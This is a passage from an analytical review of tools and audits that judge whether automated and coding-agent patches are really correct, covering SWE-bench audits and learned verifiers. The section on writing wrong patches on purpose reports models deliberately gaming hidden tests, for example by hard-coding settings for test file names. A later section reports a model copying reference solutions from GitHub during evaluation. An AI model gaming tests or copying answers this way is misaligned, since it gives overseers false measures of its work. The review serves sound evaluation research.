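On the classical set, Invalidator scored 0.21 and FixCheck 0.13, while the naturalness tool and Tian's classifier scored close to 0. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no tool scored clearly above 0. Invalidator, for example, accepted about 88% of all the patches and 89% of the correct ones. The set is small, and Nafis found that most of its overfitting labels went unreviewed, so the results don't establish which of the five tools is best.

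The naturalness tool accepted about half of the overfitting classical patches but 77% of the overfitting patches from RepairLLaMA. Williams and colleagues suggest that patches written by a language model tend to look more natural, whether or not they are right. The result is more direct evidence for this than the older studies offered, although the two sets of patches also differ in the bugs they target.

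### Random selection against the tools

Williams and colleagues then counted how many patches a developer would have to read to reach a correct one, for each of the 45 classical bugs with at least one correct patch. For an assessor, the count is the number of overfitting patches it accepted plus one, or a failure if it rejected every correct patch. RS-95 matched or beat the individual assessors on 71% to 96% of the bugs, which the paper's abstract describes as random selection outperforming them.

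"Outperforms" is too strong, because those percentages include ties. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so a random choice needs only one inspection and no assessor could do better. The last four columns of the table cover only the other 29 bugs, where an assessor could have beaten random choice, and are recounted from the published bug-by-bug figures.

| Assessor | RS-95 matched or beat it (45 bugs) | Assessor won (29 bugs) | Tied | Lost | Losses where it rejected every correct patch |
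|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness tool | 32 (71%) | 13 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 34 (76%) | 11 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| Invalidator | 37 (82%) | 8 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Tian's classifier | 38 (84%) | 7 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| FixCheck | 43 (96%) | 2 | 8 | 19 | 10 |

On these 29 bugs, the naturalness tool won more often than it lost, despite an MCC near 0. The other four lost more often than they won.

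The counting method also puts the assessors at a disadvantage. It assumes that a developer using an assessor reads every wrongly accepted patch before the first correct one, but random selection only has to find a correct patch 95% of the time. If an assessor accepted all 13 patches for Lang-55, its user would be choosing from the same patches as somebody without an assessor, yet the study would count nine inspections for the assessor and five for random selection. Invalidator accepted every overfitting patch in nine of its twelve losses. If it also accepted the correct patches, as it usually did, those nine losses were effectively ties.

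The averages over the 45 bugs show a similar pattern. RS-95 needed 9.0 inspections and RS-85 needed 7.4, while the naturalness tool needed 8.5, Invalidator 8.6, LLM4PatchCorrect 10.4, and the other two 11.3 each. When an assessor rejected every correct patch for a bug, Williams and colleagues counted the bug's whole list as inspected. LLM4PatchCorrect's count for Lang-55 was therefore 13, although someone reading the whole list would have reached a correct patch by the ninth at the latest.

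Even with fairer counting, the gains would be modest for most bugs, because three or fewer random picks already give 85% confidence for 26 of the 45. Cutting the repair tools' budget from eight hours to one did not change the pattern. RS-95 still matched or beat the assessors on 64% to 97% of the 39 remaining bugs.

Assessors help more when the list of patches is long. RS-95 was above ten for ten of the bugs, and at least one assessor did better on each of them. For Lang-59, which has four correct patches among 29, RS-95 is 15, while the naturalness tool, Invalidator and LLM4PatchCorrect each put a correct patch first. But the best assessor varies from bug to bug, and a developer can't know in advance which one it will be. On Math-33, with three correct patches among 100, FixCheck needed 27 inspections, the naturalness tool needed 96, and LLM4PatchCorrect rejected all three correct patches.

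The inspection counts also leave out the 47 classical bugs for which no repair tool produced a correct patch. A good assessor would reject every patch for these bugs, whereas random selection gives a developer no reason to stop looking. These bugs account for 157 of the 819 patches, a little over three each, so an assessor could spare developers only a limited amount of inspection.

### Opposite errors

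Invalidator accepted most patches, both correct and overfitting, while the two learned tools rejected most of both. The difference probably comes from what each tool does when it has little evidence. A dynamic tool typically needs specific evidence to reject a patch, such as a failed test or a broken invariant. If the tests don't reach the faulty behaviour, it finds no such evidence and accepts the patch. A learned tool compares the patch with labelled examples, most of which may be overfitting, and can easily reject a correct patch that looks unfamiliar.

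The two kinds of error affect developers differently. Each wrongly accepted patch gives a developer one more patch to inspect. A wrongly rejected patch does no harm if the assessor accepts another correct patch for the same bug. But if the assessor rejects every correct patch, the developer inspects all the accepted ones, finds none that is correct, and can't tell whether the repair tools failed or the assessor made a mistake. They must then either start on the rejected patches or give up on the bug.

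An assessor can reject every correct patch for a bug more often than its correct-patch recall would suggest. LLM4PatchCorrect accepts 45% of correct patches. If its verdicts on different patches were independent, it would reject both of two correct patches 30% of the time and all of five about 5% of the time. It would then reject every correct patch for about seven of the 29 bugs. It did so for 14, including Lang-55, which had five correct patches. Correct patches for the same bug tend to be similar, so an assessor that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the rest.

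Williams and colleagues suggest combining dynamic and learned tools to get the strengths of both, but their own results make this look difficult. The dynamic tools recognised 51 correct patches that both learned tools missed, while the learned tools recognised only two that both dynamic tools missed. The learned tools also rejected most of the overfitting patches that the dynamic tools caught. The patches that the learned tools accept are therefore largely a subset of those that the dynamic tools accept. Requiring both kinds of tool to accept a patch would give roughly the learned tools' verdicts, and requiring either kind to accept it would give roughly the dynamic tools'. A combination would have to use more detailed information than yes-or-no verdicts, such as the strength of each tool's evidence.

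All these comparisons use Java bugs from Defects4J, and RepairLLaMA is the only large language model among the repair tools. LLM4PatchCorrect, which represents language model judges in the 2026 study, runs on StarCoder-7B, a much smaller model than current ones. Williams and colleagues argue that leakage is unlikely because the patch sets are newer than the model's training data, but the bugs and the developers' fixes are much older than the patch sets. The study did not test ComPass, RePaCA or any judge that can search a repository and run code. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on Python patches, judges that can do both raised the odds by a factor of about 1.6, the same as LLM4PatchCorrect on RepairLLaMA's patches, though on different bugs and with stricter labels.

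## Second checks on coding-agent patches that passed their benchmark

The wrong Django patches that Shen and colleagues showed to their judges had all passed SWE-bench Verified. Since 2025, several groups have rechecked coding-agent patches that passed this benchmark and similar ones. Their estimates of how many are wrong range from under 1% to over 40%, partly because they disagree about what counts as wrong.

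### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues that the developers of 12 Python projects have already fixed. Each fix arrived in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that also contains tests. The agent receives the issue and the old version of the repository, but not the tests. Once it has submitted a patch, the benchmark runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check the issue itself.
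- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the fix, so they check for regressions.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that a patch resolves the issue only if it passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. If the issue reported that `clamp` ignores its upper bound, `clamp(15, 0, 10)` would be the fail-to-pass test and the other two calls would be pass-to-pass tests. The patch that returns 10 would again pass all three.

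These tests are hidden from a coding agent, so unlike GenProg, it can't use them to search for a patch. Its wrong patches pass when it overlooks something the tests don't check.

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The engineers looked for vague issues, unreliable environments and tests that reject correct solutions, all of which make agents look worse than they are. The screening was much less suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions.

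### PatchDiff: looking for differences from the developers' fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other test files, leaving out tests of coding style such as checks for stray spaces, 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed. This is strong evidence against those patches, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

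To find errors that no developer had written a test for, they built PatchDiff, which generates tests in three steps:

1. It runs the project's tests with each of the two patches and records the chains of function calls that lead to the changed code. The first function in a chain that lies outside the test files becomes a target. Developers test these functions directly, so they probably have definite expectations of them.
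2. It chooses up to ten targets with the shortest chains. For each one, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the relevant code and an example chain for each version. The model writes ten test files that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, the model gets two chances to repair it.
3. It discards tests that enter the program through any other function and runs the rest 20 times with each patch. A test counts if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

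PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). One of these patches was for a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version rejects but the agent's version accepts.

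A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One undecided patch addressed an issue about an error when saving a Matplotlib figure to a file. With the agent's patch, a reloaded figure has no canvas, the object it is drawn on, whereas with the developers' fix the canvas is still available. The issue doesn't mention the canvas, so settling the question would require asking the developers what they wanted.

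The study estimates that 11.0% of the accepted patches are wrong. Of the 77 differing patches that were inspected, 22 were judged wrong, and applying that rate to all 260 differing patches gives about 74. The study then adds 23 patches that failed the developers' other tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged. This calculation counts the 51 undecided patches among the 77 as correct. If they were all wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. The 11.0% is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess, although with only 77 patches inspected, chance could move it by a few points either way.

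### UTBoost: misread logs and missing tests

A benchmark can also accept a wrong patch because it misreads the test results. SWE-bench extracts the results from log files by matching text patterns. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that these patterns often failed when a log entry ran over two lines. For one Django task, the list of pass-to-pass tests contained "Regression for #9362", a comment from the log, instead of the test's name.

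Correcting the patterns changed the lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and revealed 79 wrong patches from agents on the December 2024 leaderboard. As with GenProg's harness, the existing tests would have caught some wrong patches if the benchmark had parsed their results correctly.

UTBoost then used GPT-4o to write tests that the benchmark was missing, and flagged any patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix on them. Two of the researchers reviewed each difference. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. An agent's patch passed the original test, which had gaps in both columns, but raised an error on the new test, which had a gap in only one. UTBoost found 26 tasks with insufficient tests, and the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks.

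The total was 169, so only two patches appear in both groups. Better tests alone would therefore have left most of the log-reading errors in place. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions and tied the top two agents, which had been 0.8 points apart.

### SWE-ABS: tests built to defeat wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that Shen and colleagues used for most of their labels. The method, which UTBoost's lead researcher later worked on, is more aggressive than UTBoost and builds the tests in two stages.

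In the first stage, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests. It loosens any test that depends on details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. SWE-ABS then finds the lines in the surrounding function or class that could affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

The second stage checks the new tests. GPT-5 writes variants of the developers' fix that still pass the original tests, most of them with a subtle fault. Three models vote on whether each variant behaves like the fix. If a variant behaves like the fix but fails the new tests, the tests are too strict and GPT-5 loosens them. If a variant behaves differently but passes, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. In the `clamp` example, the patch that returns 10 would be an ideal variant, and GPT-5 would add the test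 `clamp(7, 0, 5)` to reject it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The first set of generated tests rejected at least one patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the missed lines raised this to 198, and the faulty variants used in the second stage raised it much further, to 251.

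The researchers read the tests for all 500 tasks and found that, even after the loosening steps, 53 tasks still had tests tied to the developers' particular fix. They repaired these tests by hand before calculating the results above. Dropping the 53 tasks instead would have left 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total, so almost a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose tests had needed this repair.

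The paper treats 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, as a false-negative rate. That figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the tests reject correct patches. The number of rejected correct patches may not be small, since Shen and colleagues' reanalysis suggested that these tests often check behaviour the issue may not require.

One of the SWE-ABS paper's examples is open to the same doubt. The task, from a Django issue, was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches don't, so they fail if the password is configured as a number. A careful reviewer might well reject them, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

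### Writing wrong patches on purpose

The audits so far examined patches from agents that were trying to fix the issue. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked how many tasks would accept a patch that a model had deliberately made wrong. This matters when a model learns from the test results, because training can reward wrong patches that pass.

The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, with instructions to pass the tests without solving the issue. It passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which an early version of the paper reported as 28.6%. But on three of the 14 tasks, the only "wrong" patches that passed were really the developers' fix. Counting only the other 11 tasks as successes, the rate is 22.4%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) still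 quotes the early version's range of 25% to 28.5% for two collections of tasks.

A second model wrote a script for each task that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the developers' fix. The table shows how much the findings depend on which model wrote the scripts and which differences count. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that differs from the fix | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the issue |
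|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row uses the same tests. Some of the successful attacks resemble the `clamp` patch that returns 10. In one Django task, for example, the patch applies the requested security settings only for the exact file names that appear in the test. The 49 tasks come from two projects, so the percentages may not hold for the whole benchmark.

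These rates describe what the tests permit, and agents that are trying to fix an issue may rarely submit such patches. Rajan therefore checked 1,344 accepted patches on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, from the five highest-scoring models whose patches could be downloaded. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two models screened the differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed 12 of them, or 0.9% of all the patches checked. Rajan presents this as a lower bound, and no person checked the verdicts.

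TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, refuted 43.5% of the accepted DeepSWE runs it examined. It keeps a generated test if the reference fix passes it, and counts a patch as refuted if the patch fails that test. The two audits used different models and runs, so they are not directly comparable. Still, TestJack's figure is close to the 40% of patches that differed from the reference in Rajan's audit. Most of the gap between Rajan's 0.9% and TestJack's 43.5% may exist because Rajan's reviewers then dismissed nearly all of those differences as harmless or unproven.

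### Tests that reject correct fixes

Hidden tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working patches.

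The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and tasks with unfair tests are likely to be among those. If none of the other 362 tasks had such flaws, the rate for the full benchmark would be about 16%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken too. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* lists overly strict tests as one of four kinds of fault.

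*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a larger audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, looked for test assertions that might reject a correct patch. Whenever either model flagged one, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the developers' fix in that detail. The researchers counted the task as faulty only if the tests rejected such a patch. This happened on 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), and both models upheld the verdict on 963 of them. Running the tests proves that they reject the patch, but the patch's validity is still the models' judgment.

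Repairing a benchmark is slow and doesn't remove every fault. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) started from the same 731 public tasks, and an automated audit flagged 387 of them for engineers to revise. According to Rajan, its team repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 hours of engineering work. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 tasks in the new version and succeeded on 23.

The Pro V2 team also blocked internet access after a model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them. No patch assessor would have detected the copying, because a copy of the developers' fix is a correct patch, but the copying made the score a flawed measure of the model's ability.

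### What stricter checking costs

When no hidden tests are available, an agent can write its own test as a second check on a patch. *SWT-Bench* (2024) measures how well agents turn an issue into a reproduction test, which fails on the old code and passes after the developers' fix. Keeping only the patches that made the agent's own reproduction test pass doubled the coding agents' precision. But this filter also discards correct patches when the agent writes a wrong test or none at all.

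A reproduction test may pass on the developers' fix and still give the wrong result for other patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 619 tasks from three benchmarks. Each task has an average of 45 patches that passed the official tests and 89 that failed them. An agent writes a set of tests for the issue, and the benchmark runs them on every patch. The last column of the table shows how often the agent's tests both reproduced the issue and classified every patch for the task correctly.

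| Agent's model | Tasks reproduced | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column looks alarming partly because it requires the tests to judge every patch for a task correctly. A set of tests that judged each patch correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 134 patches for a typical task right only about 7% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes a perfect score on a task more likely at the same accuracy. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks whose issues were consistently easy to reproduce. The two columns before the last are more useful for judging the tests as a filter.

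If 110 of 1,000 patches that passed a benchmark were wrong, in line with the PatchDiff study's estimate, then at the rates in the table GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would leave about 13 wrong patches and remove 443 of the 890 correct ones. Opus 5's tests would leave about 16 wrong patches and remove 296 correct ones. Either set of tests would raise the share of correct patches from 89% to about 97%, but Opus 5's would be the better filter, despite their lower score in the last column, because they would remove fewer correct patches.

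Both filters would probably do worse in practice. The incorrect patches in SWEPatchTest had failed the official tests, whereas the 110 wrong patches in this example passed them and are likely to have subtler faults. The labels also favour tests that agree with the official ones. The issue for one task, from the web server Caddy, does not specify the order of some network addresses or whether an empty setting should cause an error. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order, so they accepted a patch labelled incorrect. They also required the error, so they rejected a patch labelled correct.

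When a reference fix exists, running each new test on it first catches tests that wrongly reject that fix. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches it had found, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. This check doesn't catch a test that accepts the developers' fix but rejects every other valid solution. SWE-ABS's researchers had to look for that fault by hand.

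A benchmark can sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing the task description instead of the tests. The SWE-Gym audit added requirements that the tests checked but the description had omitted. Each repaired task then had to pass the audit again, and two models both had to rate the addition as not giving away the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts met both conditions.

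## Learned verifiers that choose among a coding agent's patches

A coding agent that fails to fix an issue may succeed if it starts again, because its language model picks words partly at random and each run can take a different path through the repository. Since late 2024, several groups have let an agent attempt each issue many times and used a verifier to choose which patch to submit. The verifier only has to rank the patches for one issue, not decide whether each one is correct.

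*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines two rates. Pass@k is the share of issues for which at least one of k attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests. Best@k is the share for which the attempt chosen by the verifier passes them. The difference between the two rates is the share of issues on which the verifier chose a failing patch when a passing one was available.

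Pass@k never falls as the number of attempts grows, but best@k can level off far below it. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds on an issue, and the verifier is the imaginary assessor from the beginning, which accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. It picks at random among the patches it accepts. With 26 attempts, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds, but the chosen patch is right only 33% of the time, and more attempts don't change that. A verifier with finer scores can do better if its highest scores go to working patches. If it scores some kind of wrong patch very highly, more attempts make the agent more likely to produce one.

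### Scoring the whole work record

Pan and colleagues used SWE-Gym's 2,438 Python tasks to train both an agent and a verifier from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for code. The verifier reads the issue, all of the agent's actions and their outputs, and the resulting patch. It predicts YES or NO as the next word, and its score is the probability of YES, rescaled as in LLM4PatchCorrect. Its training data contained 1,318 runs that passed their task's tests and 1,318 that failed. Later verifiers, including SWE-RM, kept the YES-or-NO design.

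In December 2024, the agent resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. With 16 attempts per task, at least one patch resolved the task in 42.8% of cases (pass@16), and the patch the verifier chose did so in 32.0% (best@16). The verifier therefore captured about half of the possible gain over a single attempt. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised pass@k by 5.0 points but best@k by only 2.2.

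The choice of training runs mattered a lot. With eight attempts to choose from, a verifier trained on a mixture of runs resolved about 27% of the issues, while one trained only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet levelled off at about 22%, hardly better than a single attempt. A verifier apparently needs training on failures by the agent it will judge. ODS was similarly less reliable on patches from repair tools missing from its training data. But the GPT-4o and Claude runs made up only about a third of the data, so having less training data may partly explain the weaker result.

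### Tests and a scorer together

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of verifier on the same 26 attempts per issue, then combined the two kinds. Their agent, R2E-Gym-32B, resolved 34.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each in April 2025.

The first verifier runs a script of ten tests, which a second agent writes for the issue after exploring the repository. A patch scores zero if another candidate does better on the project's existing tests. Otherwise, it scores one point for each generated test it passes. The second verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that, like SWE-Gym's verifier, reads the work record and predicts YES or NO without running anything.

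The hybrid keeps only the candidates that the YES-or-NO scorer ranks highest, then adds each one's test score to its scorer value. The test score is a whole number and the scorer value lies between 0 and 1, so the scorer only breaks ties among the remaining candidates. A patch with 10 passes and a scorer value of 0.2 beats one with 9 passes and 0.9.

| How to choose among 26 attempts | Issues resolved |
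|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Scorer and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Scorer, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice (pass@26) | 64.4% |

More than half of the hybrid's gain over the scorer alone came from rerunning the project's existing tests. The generated tests added another 3.6 points. Once there were 16 attempts, generating more tests was a better use of computing time than making more attempts. Five more attempts raised best@k from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3%.

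The combination works because the two verifiers fail for different reasons. Tests often leave patches tied. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. Many tests passed on the buggy program, and many others failed on the developers' fix, usually because the test had a bug. If all ten tests for `clamp` used `hi = 10`, both patches would score 10 and the scorer would have to break the tie.

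A few tests are misleading because they pass a wrong patch and fail a correct one. A test asserting that `clamp(150, 0, 100)` returns 10 would do this. Jain and colleagues call such tests toxic and found them rare, but for some issues they made up as much as 10% of the generated tests. Having the scorer remove low-ranked candidates first probably limits the harm. The hybrid resolved 51.0% of the issues with that step and 49.8% without it.

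### The patch or the agent's account of it

The scorer has a different weakness, which is that the work record it reads mixes command output, which is evidence about the program, with the agent's remarks, which are only opinion. The record for the overfitting `clamp` patch might show `clamp(7, 0, 5)` returning 10, or contain only a remark that all edge cases work.

Jain and colleagues trained another version of the scorer on the patch alone, without the work record. Accuracy fell from 71.8% to 68.0%, and best@26 fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They also examined which passages received the most attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, in a failed SymPy run that the scorer had wrongly approved. The top two were the agent's claims that it had handled the edge cases and that the fix worked. They conclude that the scorer relies heavily on the agent's stated thoughts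 and can treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Removing the record also removes the command output, which a verifier should use. High attention to a passage doesn't show that the passage caused the verdict, and one run can't show how often this happens. A better experiment would keep the command output and change only the agent's claims. Moon and colleagues did something similar with contest solutions and found that labeling the code correct in a comment made every judge more lenient.

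### Criteria written for one repository

The verifiers compared in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* never see the work record, partly because of Jain and colleagues' finding. The method, published in January 2026, has two steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searches the repository and writes a list of criteria for the issue, each with a weight from 1 to 3. They cover the scope of the edit, the requirements in the issue, the behaviour of the program when it runs, and misconduct such as weakening a test.
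2. GPT-5 reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or not met. The patch's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all of them.

For `clamp`, the criteria might be "returns `hi` when `x` exceeds `hi`" (weight 3), "leaves the tests unchanged" (weight 2) and "edits only `clamp`" (weight 1). The correct patch would meet all three and score 1. The patch that returns 10 would meet only the last two and score 3/6, or 0.5.

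The researchers tested the method on 16 attempts per issue by each of two open models.

| How to choose among 16 attempts | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct judgement of the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
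| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice (pass@16) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing the patch most similar to the others requires no judgement of quality, yet it produced more than half the gain that the rubrics did. This method works when an agent's correct patches resemble each other more than its incorrect ones do. The rubrics' lead over GPT-5's direct judgement is smaller, at about 18 issues for one agent and 20 for the other.

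Part of that lead comes from searching the repository. When Sonnet wrote the criteria from the issue text alone, best@16 fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, which put the rubrics slightly behind GPT-5's direct judgement, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. Criteria written without the search tended to be vague, such as a requirement to change the code that handles relational operators, while those written with it named the class and method to change.

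The criteria's quality also depends on the model that writes them. On Qwen3-Coder's attempts, criteria from Qwen3-32B gave a best@16 of about 43%, only a few points above random choice, while criteria from the strongest models gave about 54%. Those models are far more capable than the agents they were grading, so a user with access to one might get better results by having it fix the issue directly. The method is most useful if cheaper models can learn to write good criteria, and the researchers report encouraging results from training Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Sonnet's records.

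The rubrics were also cheaper than the other methods that had Sonnet explore the repository. Writing criteria and grading 16 patches cost about $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for tests and $0.74 for a comparison patch.

### Predicting the test report

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces test runs with a model that predicts their outcome. Given a patch, the model reasons through the code, writes a report of which tests would pass, and ends with a reward of 1 if all would pass or 0 if any would fail. To choose among patches, *SWE-World* averages each patch's reward over three predictions.

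In February 2026, their own 32-billion-parameter agent reportedly resolved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 68.2% when the model chose among eight attempts. Choosing among the same attempts, R2E-Gym's scorer reached 59.4% and a verifier from OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, reached 59.6%.

The comparison isn't fair, however, because SWE-World's model receives the developers' fix, the benchmark's own tests, and an analysis of the bug that another model wrote with access to both. The two earlier verifiers receive none of this. A verifier that could run those tests would pick a passing patch whenever one existed, so its best@8 would equal pass@8. The 68.2% therefore measures how well the model predicts the results of tests it has been given, not how well it would choose a patch for a new bug.

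Even with this help, the model predicted the outcome correctly only 75.4% of the time on a separate set of runs. Its published scores imply that it accepted 77% of the passing patches and about 27% of the failing ones, so its acceptance raised the odds that a patch would pass by a factor of 2.9. The design is better suited to training agents, where the fixes and tests already exist and preparing thousands of repositories to run them takes a lot of resources.

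### What a verifier learns from test results

A verifier trained on test results learns to estimate the chance that a patch will pass the tests, which differs from the chance that it is correct. Suppose an agent writes four patches for `clamp`. Three wrongly return 10, and one correctly returns `hi`. All four pass the project's tests, so a perfect predictor of test results would give them equal scores. If it broke the tie at random, it would choose a wrong patch 75% of the time, and best@4 would still count the issue as resolved.

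Pass@k can also overstate how many issues have a correct patch among the attempts. If each attempt at an issue had a 2% chance of producing an overfitting patch that passes the tests, 26 independent attempts would produce at least one such patch 41% of the time.

Tests that reject correct patches can also mislead a verifier. The audit of SWE-Gym mentioned in the previous section found that the tests for 48% of the tasks rejected a patch that followed the task description. Any run that ended in such a patch would have gone into the verifier's training data as a failure. The verifier could then learn to give low scores to valid fixes that differ from the developers' own.

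Best@k can't expose these problems, because it counts a choice as a success if the patch passes the benchmark's tests. A verifier can even score lower for being stricter than the tests. In one Matplotlib issue, saving a figure crashed because one component called another without the renderer it needed. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a dummy box of size zero when the renderer was missing, which stopped the crash and passed all the tests. The patch scored low on the rubric, but rejecting it would not improve a verifier's benchmark score.

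In a sample of 100 issues, Agentic Rubrics examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. Of the criteria these patches failed, 54% pointed to a substantive concern, most often that the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or at odds with the issue. GPT-5 made these judgements and no person checked them. If they are roughly right, rubrics can catch some overfitting that the tests miss, but nearly half of their extra objections are unhelpful.

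### Cheaper verification for stronger agents

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Satori-SWE* that correct patches for hard issues are rare, so plain sampling needs many attempts to find one. Generating and reading that many patches takes a lot of work. Their method can show the model the highest-scoring patches from one batch and ask it to improve on them in the next. This makes better use of each attempt, but a wrong patch with a high score can influence later ones.

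*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how much computation verification takes. DeepSWE-Preview, an open agent model from 2025, uses about 850,000 tokens per issue to generate 16 attempts. Choosing among them with a hybrid verifier like R2E-Gym's takes about another million, mostly because the scorer has to read all 16 work records.

LatentSift, published in September 2026, avoids much of that reading by reusing the agent model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally for each token. At each step of a run, it averages these states separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the output it receives. It then compares each average with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training runs:

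step score = distance to the nearest failed state − distance to the nearest successful state.

A positive score means the step looks more like part of a successful run. LatentSift gives later steps more weight and ranks the candidates separately on reasoning, tool calls and output. It then uses each candidate's worst rank, so a candidate can't rank well in this part of the method through confident reasoning alone. A small trained scorer produces a second ranking, which has equal weight. The best eight candidates then go on to the tests and the ordinary scorer.

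On DeepSWE-Preview, LatentSift cut the tokens used for verification by 62%. Best@16 was 60.1%, compared with 59.3% for the usual procedure, a difference of about four issues. On R2E-Gym-32B, LatentSift reached 47.7%, better than that agent's own verifier (46.6%) but worse than DeepSWE's (49.7%). The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

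*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, October 2026) intervenes during a run, before there is a finished patch to judge. Its four-billion-parameter verifier scores the agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier picks one. GPT-5.6, a stronger model, supplied the training labels by rating possible actions after seeing their immediate results, so the verifier learned to predict those ratings instead of test outcomes.

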